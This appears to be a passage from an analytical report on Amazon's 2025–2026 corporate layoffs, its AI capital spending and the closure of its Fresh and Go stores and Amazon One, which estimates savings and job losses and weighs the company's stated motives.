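Spending then grew faster than Amazon had planned. In July 2026 it raised its spending plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, noted that the total covers robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as AI data centres. Amazon said on the October earnings call that most of the money was for AWS and that it would spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report of the call.

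Amazon filled the gap mainly by borrowing. It raised $14.9 billion in long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and another $67 billion in the first half of 2026, after raising less than $1 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It also spent almost $40 billion in the first half of 2026 on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, spending that free cash flow excludes. Even so, it held $80.9 billion in cash at the end of June, about $19 billion more than a year earlier.

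### How much the layoffs save

Amazon has not said how much it expects to save. Outside estimates usually assume that each role costs $200,000–350,000 a year. *Amazon could cut 14,000 managers soon and save $3 billion a year* (Kim, 2024) reports that Morgan Stanley used this range in October 2024 for the managers it thought Amazon might dismiss. At that cost per role, cutting 30,000 roles would save $6–10.5 billion a year, or about 3–5% of planned capital expenditure for 2026.

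The upper end is probably too high because Morgan Stanley's rates were for managers, who held only about 22% of the jobs in Washington's October notice. Senior engineers may cost as much, but recruiters and administrative assistants generally do not. Morgan Stanley estimated total savings of $2.1–3.6 billion for 13,834 managers, less than a full year's savings at those rates, probably because the savings would have started only in the spring of 2025.

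Andriyanto's *Amazon Cuts 30,000 Jobs as $200B AI Bet Reshapes Workforce* repeats two estimates of the savings from these cuts, $6–8 billion from Investing.com and $3–4 billion from TechBuzz, but gives no method for either. According to TipRanks, a website that collects analysts' opinions, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley expected the 18,000 job cuts of January 2023 to save about $3.6 billion a year.

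| Estimate | Annual cost per role | Savings from 30,000 roles | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechBuzz, in Andriyanto | $100,000–133,000 | $3–4 billion | 1.4–1.8% |
| Gergely, for the October round | $143,000–286,000 | $4.3–8.6 billion | 1.9–3.9% |
| Morgan Stanley in 2023, in TipRanks | $200,000 | $6 billion | 2.7% |
| Investing.com, in Andriyanto | $200,000–267,000 | $6–8 billion | 2.7–3.6% |
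| Morgan Stanley in 2024, in Kim | $200,000–350,000 | $6–10.5 billion | 2.7–4.8% |

None of these estimates is good enough to replace the assumption, but using one would not change the conclusion, because even the highest is less than 5% of the year's capital expenditure.

The net saving is smaller than any of these figures. Amazon kept hiring in some areas, and the two severance charges offset between a quarter and two-fifths of the first year's savings, based on the $6–10.5 billion range. Some of the pay would also have been in shares. Amazon records employee shares as an expense ($19.5 billion in 2025), but issuing them uses no cash. Cutting a well-paid engineer's job therefore raises profit by more than it raises free cash flow.

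### Too small to pay for the data centres

Amazon's capital expenditure was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 鲍. At that rate, a year of savings from the layoffs would pay for one to two weeks of that spending. In July, Amazon raised its spending plan for 2026 by $20 billion, two to three times the yearly savings.

Gergely reached a similar conclusion about the October round, but he overstated Amazon's free cash flow. He put it at about $32 billion and estimated that Amazon could build three more AI projects the size of the $11 billion Project Rainier without touching its reserves. Amazon had just reported $14.8 billion, which would pay for one. His main point still holds, because $2–4 billion was small compared with either the spending or the amount Amazon could borrow.

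The case that layoffs help fund capital spending is stronger at Oracle, a smaller rival in cloud computing. Oracle's capital expenditure slightly exceeded its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. It then planned to spend $50 billion the following year, when analysts expected operating cash flow of about $22 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's job cuts would free $8–10 billion in cash flow, The Next Web (2026) reported. That is 16–20% of the planned capital expenditure, compared with 3–5% at Amazon. Some banks had also reportedly raised Oracle's borrowing costs or stopped financing certain data centres. Oracle may therefore need the money from layoffs to keep building, whereas Amazon could borrow several times as much in a single quarter.

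### Large enough to protect profits

Comparing salary savings with capital expenditure also somewhat understates how much the savings could help finance AI, because Amazon buys a chip once but saves a salary every year. When Amazon calculates profit, it spreads the cost of equipment over its years of use, which is called depreciation. A $50,000 server that lasts five years reduces profit by $10,000 a year.

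Amazon's depreciation and related costs rose from $58.6 billion in the year to June 2025 to $75.2 billion in the year to June 2026. The total includes other items, such as film and television content, but much of the increase must have come from data centres. Savings of $6–10.5 billion would offset between a third and two-thirds of the $16.6 billion increase. In January 2025, Amazon also shortened the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, which added $1.4 billion to costs in 2025.

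In October 2025, Bank of America analyst Justin Post said he expected the cuts to help offset rising depreciation and gave them as a reason to buy the shares, according to TipRanks' *Amazon’s Strategic Workforce Reduction and AI Investments Drive Buy Rating*. Another analyst, Sky Canaves, said Amazon was under pressure to deliver short-term benefits while it waited for AI infrastructure to pay off, according to Tech.co's *Amazon Might Lay Off 30,000 Corporate Employees This Week* (2025). Alan Cohen of the currency comparison site RationalFX said in LeadDev that payroll is one of the easiest large costs to change, while data centres often involve multi-year commitments.

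The layoffs probably save Amazon more each year than it would pay in interest on its new debt. The company borrowed about $82 billion long-term in the year to June 2026, which would cost about $4 billion a year at an assumed interest rate of 5%. The estimated savings of $6–10.5 billion are also more than half of Amazon's 2025 free cash flow of $11.2 billion, although by September 2026 they would have covered only a fraction of the shortfall.

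This claim, that the layoffs made the investment easier to present to shareholders, is weaker than the one Schloesser and others have made, because it does not imply that Amazon needed the layoffs in order to build. Like Challenger's looser version of the argument, it would apply to almost any layoff.

### The record margin and Jassy's denial

Amazon's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% a year earlier. The 2025 quarter included the $1.8 billion severance charge and a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Without these charges, the 2025 margin would have been 12.0% and the increase about 1.9 percentage points.

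A quarter of the estimated yearly savings would be $1.5–2.6 billion, or 0.7–1.3% of sales. The layoffs could therefore have raised the margin noticeably, but AWS probably raised it more. AWS earns far more on each dollar of sales than retail does, and its share of Amazon's sales grew from 18% to 23% over the year. That change alone would have added about 1.3 percentage points to the margin if each segment's margin had stayed the same. Rising depreciation pulled the margin down, so the gains from AWS and lower payroll can add up to more than the total improvement.

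The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, also affects the comparison. In most large countries, Amazon moved the sale from the third quarter in 2025 to the second in 2026, which reduced the share of low-margin retail sales in the record quarter. But the margin was already 13.7% in the second quarter, even with the sale included, so the change of date does not explain the high level.

Jassy's statement that the October cuts were "not really financially driven" is credible if he meant that Amazon did not need the money, though the record margin does not settle the question. Without the two special charges, Amazon would have earned $21.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 25% more than a year earlier. According to 鲍, Jassy insisted on the October 2026 call that Amazon could afford its investment plan, and the company's borrowing supports that claim.

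It is less convincing if the phrase includes a wish to keep profits growing as depreciation rises. Amazon knew in September 2025 that it was about to spend far more on equipment and that the cost would reduce its profits for years. Its executives are unlikely to have ignored savings of several billion dollars a year, even if they wanted fewer layers of management for other reasons. But the accounts don't show whether the savings were a reason for the cuts or a welcome side effect. Shareholders seem to care about cash as well as margins. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day it announced the record, partly because investors were worried about how fast it was using up its cash.

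Gergely suspected another financial motive, that Amazon was preparing for Americans to spend less. But North American sales grew by 10% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 12% in the first quarter of 2026. Sales over the next two quarters together were about 11% higher than a year earlier, although growth rose to 16% in the second quarter and fell to 6% in the third because Prime Day moved. Amazon did give a cautious forecast for the 2026 holiday season, a year after the first round of layoffs. If executives expected a fall in spending when they planned the cuts in the summer of 2025, it had not come by September 2026.

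## Why Amazon closed its Fresh and Go stores

Amazon recorded $610 million of impairments at the end of 2025, mainly for physical stores, after a long run of disappointments in physical retail. According to *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores* (Wahba, 2026), it had already opened and closed bookshops, mall electronics kiosks, a chain called 4-Star that sold toys and kitchen goods, and a clothes shop called Style. Amazon kept trying because most shopping still happens in person. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that physical stores account for nearly 80% of retail (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

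### How Just Walk Out charges a shopper

Amazon opened its first Go convenience store in Seattle in 2018. *Amazon to close Amazon Go, Amazon Fresh locations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes how customers could take milk, potato chips or a salad off the shelf and leave, with Amazon charging them afterwards. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had made the project a priority.

Amazon (2024) describes how Just Walk Out, the system behind the stores, tracks purchases. Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance, originally with a code in Amazon's app and later also with a bank card or the palm of a hand. The system links each shopper to a payment method and assigns a temporary number for the visit. Cameras and weight sensors detect when a hand touches a product on a shelf. Machine-learning models then identify who took which item and add it to that person's virtual basket. When the shopper leaves,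 the system discards the number and Amazon sends a receipt.

The models cannot always identify with confidence who took what. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that each judgement has a confidence level. If it falls below a set threshold, an employee may check the video before Amazon issues the receipt. Employees also examine cases close to the threshold to find out what would have raised the confidence level, and they label video to train the models.

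How much of this work people did is disputed. The Information reported in 2023 that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video and double-checking some transactions. About 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review at that time, against a target of 20 to 50, according to a summary of that reporting in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. The story spread widely in April 2024, often distorted into the claim that people in India were watching shoppers live. Amazon denied that, and an AWS executive told the research firm Forrester that claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis" (*No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, 2024).

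Kumar agreed that employees had labelled a significant share of early transactions in large stores, but he thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He said they did this to train the models, after the shopper had been billed, and that only a small share of receipts needed checking. The cost of labelling for training should fall as the models improve, whereas checking receipts costs money on every doubtful sale. Kumar would not give the current rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers added to the cost of running the stores.

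The equipment was a more obvious expense. Kumar said the cost of Just Walk Out rises with the floor area it covers, which makes the system hardest to justify in a large store with thin margins. Forrester reported that Amazon considered profit per square foot when choosing sites, and that airports and stadiums did well because they charge high prices for items such as bottled water.

### The Fresh supermarkets

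Amazon first used the Fresh name in 2007, for an online grocery service in the Seattle area. The first Fresh supermarket opened in 2020 in Woodland Hills, California, according to Grocery Dive. Walmart and Target had begun offering pickup of online orders at their many stores, which Amazon could not easily match with the smaller Whole Foods chain. Fresh stores therefore had an area for collecting orders and returning parcels, with prepared food nearby to tempt people who came in for either. Fortune (2021) noted that Amazon had a habit of quietly dropping shop formats, but said Fresh seemed unlikely to be one of them.

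In Britain, Amazon used the Fresh name for the small Just Walk Out shops that it called Go elsewhere. The first British shop opened in London in 2021, according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*.

The American supermarkets soon ran into trouble. In February 2023 Jassy told investors that Amazon would not expand the chain until it found a version that stood out from other shops and made economic sense. That July, Amazon cut hundreds of "zone leads", who managed sections of individual stores, according to Fortune (2023), citing a Washington Post report. Arun Sundaram, an analyst at CFRA Research, said at the time that Amazon was "another regular grocery retailer" (Michigan Public (2023)).

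Amazon then changed the stores' layout and the products they sold. In April 2024 it also announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from the 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores in the United States that used it. It replaced the system with the Dash Cart, a shopping trolley that scans and weighs items and shows a running total on a screen. Kumar told Del Rey that people on a big weekly shop want to know how much they are spending and whether their coupons have worked, and Just Walk Out didn't show either until the receipt arrived. Kumar also said that every change to the layout or the products meant retraining the system, and that the trolleys were cheaper because Amazon needed only enough of them for the shoppers in the store.

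Amazon reported that Dash Cart users spent 10% more than other Fresh customers. This is weak evidence that the carts raised sales, because people planning a large shop have more reason to use one.

Amazon resumed opening stores, with two on Long Island in October 2024 and at least one in Maryland in 2025, but it was also closing them. The Long Island store in Plainview shut on 28 September 2025, less than a year after it opened. In the same week, according to Chain Store Age, Amazon told staff in La Verne, California, that their store and three others nearby would close in November. Those closures followed four others in the United States earlier that year. Amazon also announced in September that it planned to close all 19 of its British Fresh shops and turn five of them into Whole Foods stores.

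Amazon explained the California closures by saying that some locations worked better than others, which suggested that it still meant to keep the rest of the chain. On the October earnings call, however, analysts asked whether Amazon still needed Fresh stores when so many people were ordering groceries online, according to Chain Drug Review's *Amazon to shutter all Go and Fresh stores*. Jassy talked about the growth of same-day delivery.

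### The decision to close all 72

Amazon confirmed to Axios on 27 January 2026 that it was closing 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores (*Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods*). Wahba counted 58 Fresh and 14 Go stores. Both counts total 72, so the most likely explanation is that one store was classified differently.

Most of the stores closed permanently on Sunday 1 February, five days after the announcement. The California stores were to stay open for another 45 days, until the middle of March, because of the state's notice rules.

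Amazon said it had seen "encouraging signals" in the stores but had not found a way to make them stand out for shoppers, or "the right economic model" for opening many more. Jassy had set these same two conditions three years earlier, which makes the explanation more believable. It also suggests that the redesigned stores had failed to meet those conditions rather than suffered a sudden setback.

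Amazon's wording did not quite admit that the chains were losing money, since a store can be profitable and still not be worth expanding to hundreds of locations. Some of the reporting was harsher. Parrish (2026), in *Former Amazon Fresh supermarket on Long Island to become Whole Foods*, wrote that Fresh had struggled with profitability for years. Amazon has never published the chain's results, but the impairment also suggests that Fresh had trouble making a profit.

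### Poor shops, or shops ahead of their time

Outside analysts mostly blamed the merchandise. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData told Axios that neither chain had given shoppers a clear reason to choose it. He also told Wahba that both lacked the skill in choosing and displaying goods that a physical shop needs. Wahba called the merchandise "blah" and said clever technology could not hide that.

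Jason Buechel, who runs Amazon's grocery stores and Whole Foods, gave a more flattering explanation in October 2026. He told Brady (2026), in *Whole Foods CEO says grocery will turn Amazon from the 'everything store'*, that in some cases Amazon had been "a little bit ahead" of what customers wanted from a physical store. Brady's report that customers had not loved the Go stores' lack of a formal checkout gives this some support.

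Buechel's account explains the closure of Fresh poorly. Amazon removed Just Walk Out from those stores in 2024, and nearly two years later they still had not become a business it wanted to expand. The Dash Cart was also new, but it was optional. His account also doesn't fit the success of Just Walk Out elsewhere. By January 2026 more than 360 sites belonging to other companies, in five countries, were using it, so plenty of people were willing to shop that way. They did so mostly in places such as stadiums and hospitals, where they were in a hurry and had few other shops to choose from, while a Go store on a city street had to compete with many other places selling sandwiches.

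Amazon also needed the supermarkets less than when it designed them. They were partly meant as places to collect online orders, but in 2025 Amazon began delivering fresh food within hours from the same buildings as its other goods. By Amazon's figures, sales of perishables through this service grew 40-fold in a year, though they started close to zero, so the growth rate is a poor measure of the size of the business. The service reached about 2,300 cities and towns by January 2026, and Amazon could add another without fitting out a supermarket there.

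These accounts are compatible. Fresh might have survived if its food had been more appealing or if Amazon had needed its stores to distribute online orders, but it had neither advantage.

### What Amazon kept and what it has opened since

Amazon stayed in the grocery business. It said its gross grocery sales, including household essentials, were more than $150 billion a year, and it kept the Fresh name for its online service. It planned to open more than 100 Whole Foods stores over the next few years and to increase the number of small Whole Foods Daily Shops from five to ten by the end of 2026. It also continued two experiments in selling ordinary groceries beside Whole Foods, in Chicago and near Philadelphia.

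Whole Foods had done better than Fresh, but perhaps not as well as Amazon implied. Amazon said Whole Foods' sales had grown by more than 40% since it acquired the chain in 2017. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over about the same period and the chain opened new stores, so sales per store probably grew little after inflation.

The largest new project is a supercentre in Orland Park, Illinois, which will sell groceries and general merchandise. The village board approved the plan by five votes to two in January 2026, according to CoStar, the week before Amazon announced the closures. The Real Deal (2026) reported that Amazon then paid $21.5 million for the 35-acre site. The 229,000-square-foot building will be more than seven times the size of the former Fresh store in Fairfax City, Virginia. Amazon expects to open it in 2027.

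The announced plans suggest that Amazon closed the stores because it wanted different shops, rather than to pay for data centres. Amazon will save whatever the 72 shops were losing, but it has committed money to more than 100 others and to the biggest store it has ever built. Wahba mentions that Amazon was also moving resources into AI, and some of the savings may have gone there.

Conversions to Whole Foods have been slow. *Whole Foods replacing shuttered Amazon Fresh in Fairfax City* (Woolsey, 2026) reports that signs for a Whole Foods appeared at the Fairfax City store only in late 2026. The building was still empty on 2 December, ten months after Fresh closed, and Woolsey found no application for a building permit. In August, Amazon confirmed that the Fresh store in Oceanside, on Long Island, would become a Whole Foods, but gave no opening date. Amazon was still paying rent on the empty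 building and had assigned the lease to Whole Foods. It did not answer when Newsday asked how many Fresh stores it would convert.

Other sites have gone to competitors. A Japanese grocer is taking over the former Fresh store on Aurora Avenue in North Seattle (KIRO 7, *Japanese grocer to open first Seattle store in Aurora’s former Amazon Fresh*, 2026). Whole Foods has been opening stores elsewhere, including one in Elk Grove, California, in September 2026 (Padilla, *Elk Grove gets its first Whole Foods as new store opens Wednesday*, 2026). Amazon's physical store sales rose by 2% to $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though the Fresh and Go stores had all closed. New Whole Foods stores will have made up some of the lost sales, but the closed stores were probably a small part of the total.

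The people who worked at Fresh stopped being paid at the end of April, long before a Whole Foods could open in Fairfax City or Oceanside and offer them work.

### The end of Amazon One

Amazon One, the palm-recognition service that Amazon dropped in the same week, had spread much further than the Go and Fresh stores. It recorded the surface of a person's palm and the veins beneath it, and matched them to an account so the person could enter a building or pay. In 2024 Amazon offered it in more than 500 Whole Foods stores and at more than 150 sites run by other companies. Amazon said people had used it over eight million times and that more than 80% of users in its own shops used it again.

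Amazon One's retail service was due to end in early June 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon's physical retail reset and layoffs both reflect efficiency drive*. Closing 72 stores did not require ending it, because Whole Foods could have kept using the scanners. Amazon must have decided this separately, which is evidence that the company was reviewing its retail projects more generally that winter.

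Eight million uses is also a modest number. It averages about 12,000 for each of the roughly 650 sites since the service began, and a busy supermarket can serve that many customers in a week.

### How many store workers lost their jobs

Amazon did not say how many people worked in the stores, but it had to notify state governments. Money Digest's *Amazon Announced Another Round Of Massive Layoffs* (2026) includes figures from six states.

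| State | Store workers given notice | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| California | 3,855 | Stores that stayed open until about mid-March |
| Pennsylvania | 983 | Six Fresh stores near Philadelphia |
| New Jersey | 871 | Mostly in counties with Fresh stores; may include some office staff |
| Maryland | 742 | Five Fresh stores |
| Virginia | 691 | Five places in the north of the state |
| Washington | 401 | 11 sites around Seattle |
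| Total | 7,543 | |

Pennsylvania's notice lists 205 workers at the store in Philadelphia's Northern Liberties district and between 127 and 189 at each of the other five stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers at shuttering Amazon Fresh* (2026). The six counts add up to the Pennsylvania total of 983.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) also supports California's figure. It gives a total of 4,865 Amazon workers in the state across stores and offices. The 1,025 office jobs on California's own list and the 3,855 store jobs add up to 4,880, a difference of 15.

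The tally leaves out Illinois and New York, which both had Fresh stores. Newsday reported that the closures affected more than 300 employees on Long Island. The 11 stores in Pennsylvania and Maryland averaged 157 workers each, and at that rate 57 Fresh stores would have employed about 9,000. The Go stores were much smaller and would add few workers to that total.

Store workers who did not move to another job at Amazon were to receive 90 days of full pay and benefits. Amazon has not reported how many moved to another job there.

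The store workers lost their jobs because the stores closed, not because AI replaced them. Amazon had designed Just Walk Out to do the work of cashiers, but most of these workers had worked in supermarkets where Amazon had removed the system or never installed it.

### Whether the store workers are part of the 16,000

There is strong evidence that the store workers were not among the 16,000 people in the January round of layoffs. If they had been, more than half of that round would have had nothing to do with management layers or office work.

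In Washington state, Amazon filed a notice for 401 workers on 28 January and another for 2,198 two days later, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations*. Amazon described the first as the permanent closure of certain sites and the second as layoffs (Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026)). GeekWire first wrote that the store cuts "appear to be separate" from the 16,000 corporate layoffs, and later wrote that they were separate.

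Amazon appears to have left the store workers out of its worldwide total of 16,000 job cuts. *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (Soper and Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed the 16,000 were corporate employees. The leaks before both rounds also concerned corporate jobs, and the leaked total of 30,000 matches the announced cuts only if all 16,000 were corporate. The separate paperwork for the store workers is weaker evidence, since a company can file two notices for one programme.

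The available figures cannot settle whether the 16,000 job cuts in January included store workers. Layoff notices for offices in four states covered a third of the October cuts but just over a fifth of January's. Excluding 9,000 store workers would raise the January share to about half, which is no closer to October's. Including them would help explain why the second severance charge was so small for a round of that size, but Amazon's early booking of some January costs also explains it.

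The 16,000 figure therefore almost certainly excludes the store workers. Adding them would bring the jobs Amazon cut in the last week of January to about 25,000, and the total since October to about 39,000. News reports that put the whole restructuring at 30,000 jobs leave out nearly a quarter of the people who received notice.

### Office jobs that depended on the stores

Supermarket chains also employ people outside their stores, such as buyers, planners and software engineers. Wahba wrote that the 16,000 corporate cuts included "some related to the Go and Fresh closures", but Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesperson, told Axios on the day of the corporate announcement that the job cuts were unrelated to the store changes.

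Both statements could be true if Glasser meant that Amazon had different reasons for cutting corporate jobs and closing the stores. Amazon could still have counted a laid-off Fresh buyer among the 16,000. If he meant that no corporate job disappeared because of the closures, he was probably wrong, because Amazon is unlikely to have still needed all the corporate staff who worked on the 72 shops it shut. However, Wahba gave no number or source for his statement.

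The January layoffs are unlikely to have included a large number of office staff who supported the stores. Amazon has about 29 corporate employees for every 100 others company-wide. At that ratio, the stores' 9,000 workers would have had about 2,600 office colleagues, equal to 16% of the January layoffs. The real figure was probably well below that, because the company-wide ratio includes AWS, which employs mostly office and technical staff, and because Amazon still needed engineers for Just Walk Out and buyers for its online grocery service.

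### One overhaul or two decisions

Several journalists have treated the closures and the layoffs as parts of the same effort. Soper and Bishop called the layoffs part of "a broader reset" that included the stores and Amazon One. Reuters, in a story published by KSL, described both as part of Jassy's attempt to reduce bureaucracy and abandon underperforming businesses. Axios printed Glasser's denial and described the closures as "an unrelated move", but its headline attributed the closures and the layoffs to one drive for efficiency.

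The timing partly supports this view. Amazon announced the closures, the end of Amazon One and the layoffs within two days. The layoffs and store closures also overlapped earlier than most coverage reported. By 30 September 2025, Amazon considered large corporate layoffs probable enough to record their cost. That month it also announced the British closures and shut the Plainview store. Senior executives were therefore deciding which shops to keep and how many office staff to cut at about the same time.

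The shared leaving date of 28 April is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon gave both groups about 90 days' notice in the same week. The choice of week may also have an ordinary explanation. The holiday season had just ended, Amazon was due to report its quarterly results on 5 February, and a company with two pieces of bad news has reasons to announce them before it reports to investors.

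There is a case that the store closures and the layoffs were separate decisions, because they came about differently. Jassy set his conditions for Fresh in February 2023, more than 18 months before his memo about layers of management, and Amazon spent the time in between redesigning the stores. Amazon's reasons for the closures concerned customers and costs per shop, while Galetti's reasons for the layoffs concerned how quickly office staff could make decisions. The closures removed whole workplaces, from shelf stackers to managers, while the layoffs shrank teams in AWS and other divisions that Amazon was keeping. Amazon also planned to spend more on physical shops, which does not fit well with a general programme of cuts.

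Amazon had some interest in presenting the layoffs and the store closures as separate. Jassy had told staff and investors that the layoffs were about culture, and a visible business failure in the same week could lead people to the simpler conclusion that he was cutting costs. Glasser's denial therefore deserves some caution, but the history of the stores mostly supports it.

Amazon most likely decided on the store closures and the layoffs separately, during the same planning season, under a chief executive who wanted his managers to stop spending on things that were not working. Both decisions reflect that attitude, but it is too general to make the closures an explanation for the layoffs. Even on the generous estimate of 2,600 office jobs, the stores would account for about a sixth of January's corporate cuts and under a tenth of the 30,000 total. Leaving weak businesses could explain more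 of the total only if Amazon was also giving up on other projects. The best candidate is gaming, which lost many jobs in October.

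## Further job cuts after January 2026

Amazon cut corporate jobs at least six more times between March and December 2026. The four cuts whose size is known each affected 1,000 people or fewer. Amazon confirmed most of these cuts only after journalists had heard about them, and Galetti issued no memo explaining them.

### The cuts from March to December

| Date in 2026 | Part of the company | Jobs cut |
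|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Robotics | At least 100 |
| May | Selling Partner Services | "Small number" |
| May to early June | Various teams in Washington state | 57 (may overlap with the line above) |
| 22 July | Artificial general intelligence | Not disclosed |
| 6–7 October | Mainly the stores division | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 28 October | Devices and services | About 250 |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 |

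Two people told Reuters that Amazon's robotics unit, which designs machines for its warehouses, had lost at least 100 white-collar jobs, according to Bensinger's *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* (2026). That would be about 3% of the unit, which had more than 3,000 staff in 2025, according to Futurism's *Robo Redux*. Amazon said it regularly reviewed its organisations to make sure teams were well placed to innovate. Scott Dresser, a vice president in the unit, told staff that the changes were "difficult but necessary" and that robotics remained a "strategic priority", according to Thubron's *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*.

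In May, Amazon cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, which helps outside merchants join its marketplace, ship their goods and manage their accounts. Amazon did not tell Retail Insight Network how many jobs it cut there. Free Press Journal reported that the company again attributed the cuts to a regular review of its structure. A state filing then showed 57 job cuts in Washington during May and early June. GeekWire reported that they included 16 software engineers as well as product managers, marketing staff, directors and senior managers.

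In July Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, which builds its large AI models. AGI usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. A spokesperson said Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" and would keep investing in the most important areas, according to Millward's *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026).

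The first October cut affected staff in the United States, India and Britain, according to Sinkewicz's *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (2026). Bishop's *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (2026) lists customer service, seller support and retail engineering among the teams that lost jobs. The cuts came during Prime Big Deal Days, a two-day sale.

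On 28 October, exactly a year after the first large round, Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, most of them in software development. It said it wanted to operate more efficiently and match its workforce to its product plans, according to Quasim's *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (2026).

Reuters' source put the December cut at fewer than 1,000 people and GeekWire put it at a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon spokesperson Glasser called it a "relatively small number of roles" and said the new structure would help teams deliver on their priorities, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

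Amazon had already announced some of the 2026 departures that looked like new cuts. TechRepublic reported in April that layoffs had taken effect in several states on the 28th, when the notice period from January ended. In November, Amazon said that 95 layoffs in a notice to Washington state were part of cuts it had already announced. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) applied that remark to the December cut, but KIRO 7 reported it about the November notice.

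The dates in that notice also suggest that the table is incomplete. The first of the 95 people were due to leave on 7 December after at least 90 days' notice, so Amazon must have told them by 8 September, a month before the October retail cut. They may have been part of the July cut and received longer notice than usual, or part of a smaller cut in late summer.

### Whether Amazon kept its January promise

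In January, Galetti wrote that regular broad reductions were "not our plan". Taken strictly, her statement ruled out only company-wide layoffs every few months, but an anxious employee could have understood it to mean that the repeated rounds were over.

Amazon kept the strict promise. Even if the October retail cut and the December cut each came to 1,000 jobs, the four cuts of known size would total about 2,350, or less than 8% of the 30,000. Amazon called the May cut small, and the July cut affected only parts of one group. None of the later cuts affected the whole company, as the October 2025 and January 2026 rounds had.

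In April, Amazon also denied a rumor that it would cut another 14,000 jobs in May. The claim had appeared in an anonymous post on Blind, a forum for employees, and a Chinese technology site had repeated it. Amazon called the reports "false and not based in fact", according to The American Bazaar. No round of that size followed.

The loose promise held up less well. The six confirmed cuts came about eight weeks apart on average, and some employees went through several. Amazon cut jobs in devices in both large rounds and again in October 2026. It cut jobs in the AGI group in January, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026), and again in July. Teams that support sellers lost jobs in May and October. In an anonymous online post, a person who reported losing a job in April, along with several teammates, guessed that Amazon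 was now "laying off in small batches", according to The American Bazaar (2026). The later cuts fit that description.

Galetti wrote in her October memo that Amazon would keep "reducing in some areas and hiring in others" as it entered 2026, DW reported. Her January memo allowed for further adjustments by individual teams, and Bensinger took the January announcement as a hint that layoffs would continue.

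In the two years before October 2025, Amazon had also gradually cut small numbers of jobs in books, devices and its podcast business, Wondery, according to DW. It cut jobs in books and devices again in 2026. The later cuts therefore look more like a return to this earlier pattern than a third large round spread over time.

Corporate employees' risk of losing their jobs fell sharply after the two large rounds, which removed roughly 9% of a corporate workforce of about 350,000 in three months. The four later cuts of known size removed about 0.7% of the remaining 320,000 in nine months. Including the May and July cuts would raise that figure somewhat.

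### What the later cuts suggest about motive

A company with more than 300,000 office staff is usually cutting jobs somewhere, so the small cuts of 2026 are weak evidence about why Amazon made the large ones. The reasons may also have differed from team to team.

The July cut looks more like a change of priorities than a replacement of workers by AI. Amazon had already reorganised its work on AI models in December 2025, when it put the AGI group under Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president who also took charge of chip design and quantum computing, according to Sunil's *Amazon to lay off employees in Artificial General Intelligence unit* (2026). Rohit Prasad, who had overseen AGI, left at the end of 2025, and David Luan, the head of its AGI Lab, left in February 2026. A new leader who inherits several projects has reason to drop some of them, whether or not AI can do the employees' work.

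AI substitution may still have played a small part. Some of the employees who said online that the July cuts had affected them worked in AGI data services. If their work included labelling or checking training data, newer models could have taken over some of it, though Amazon did not give that as a reason.

The cut fits poorly with the simplest form of the AI financing explanation, since it saved money on Amazon's own AI research. But AI spending covers more than research. Bedrock, the AWS service, also sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Amazon can earn money from AI without having the best model of its own. Amazon's AI and chip businesses had each passed an annual sales rate of $25 billion by the second quarter, according to Quasim. Amazon could have moved money from researchers to chips and data centres, though it did not say so in its statement about the July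 cut.

The later cuts free up little money for data centres. At $200,000–350,000 per role, cutting 2,350 jobs would save $0.5–0.8 billion a year, at most about 0.4% of planned capital expenditure for 2026.

The robotics cut came soon after Amazon stopped work on Blue Jay, a multi-armed warehouse robot it had shown publicly only in October 2025. Thubron reported that Blue Jay was expensive to make and that its ceiling mounting made it hard to install. The job cut appears to be part of abandoning a weak project, although neither Thubron nor Bensinger reported that the people who lost their jobs had worked on Blue Jay. Robotics engineers design machines to do warehouse work, so the cut is not a sign that robots had replaced office staff.

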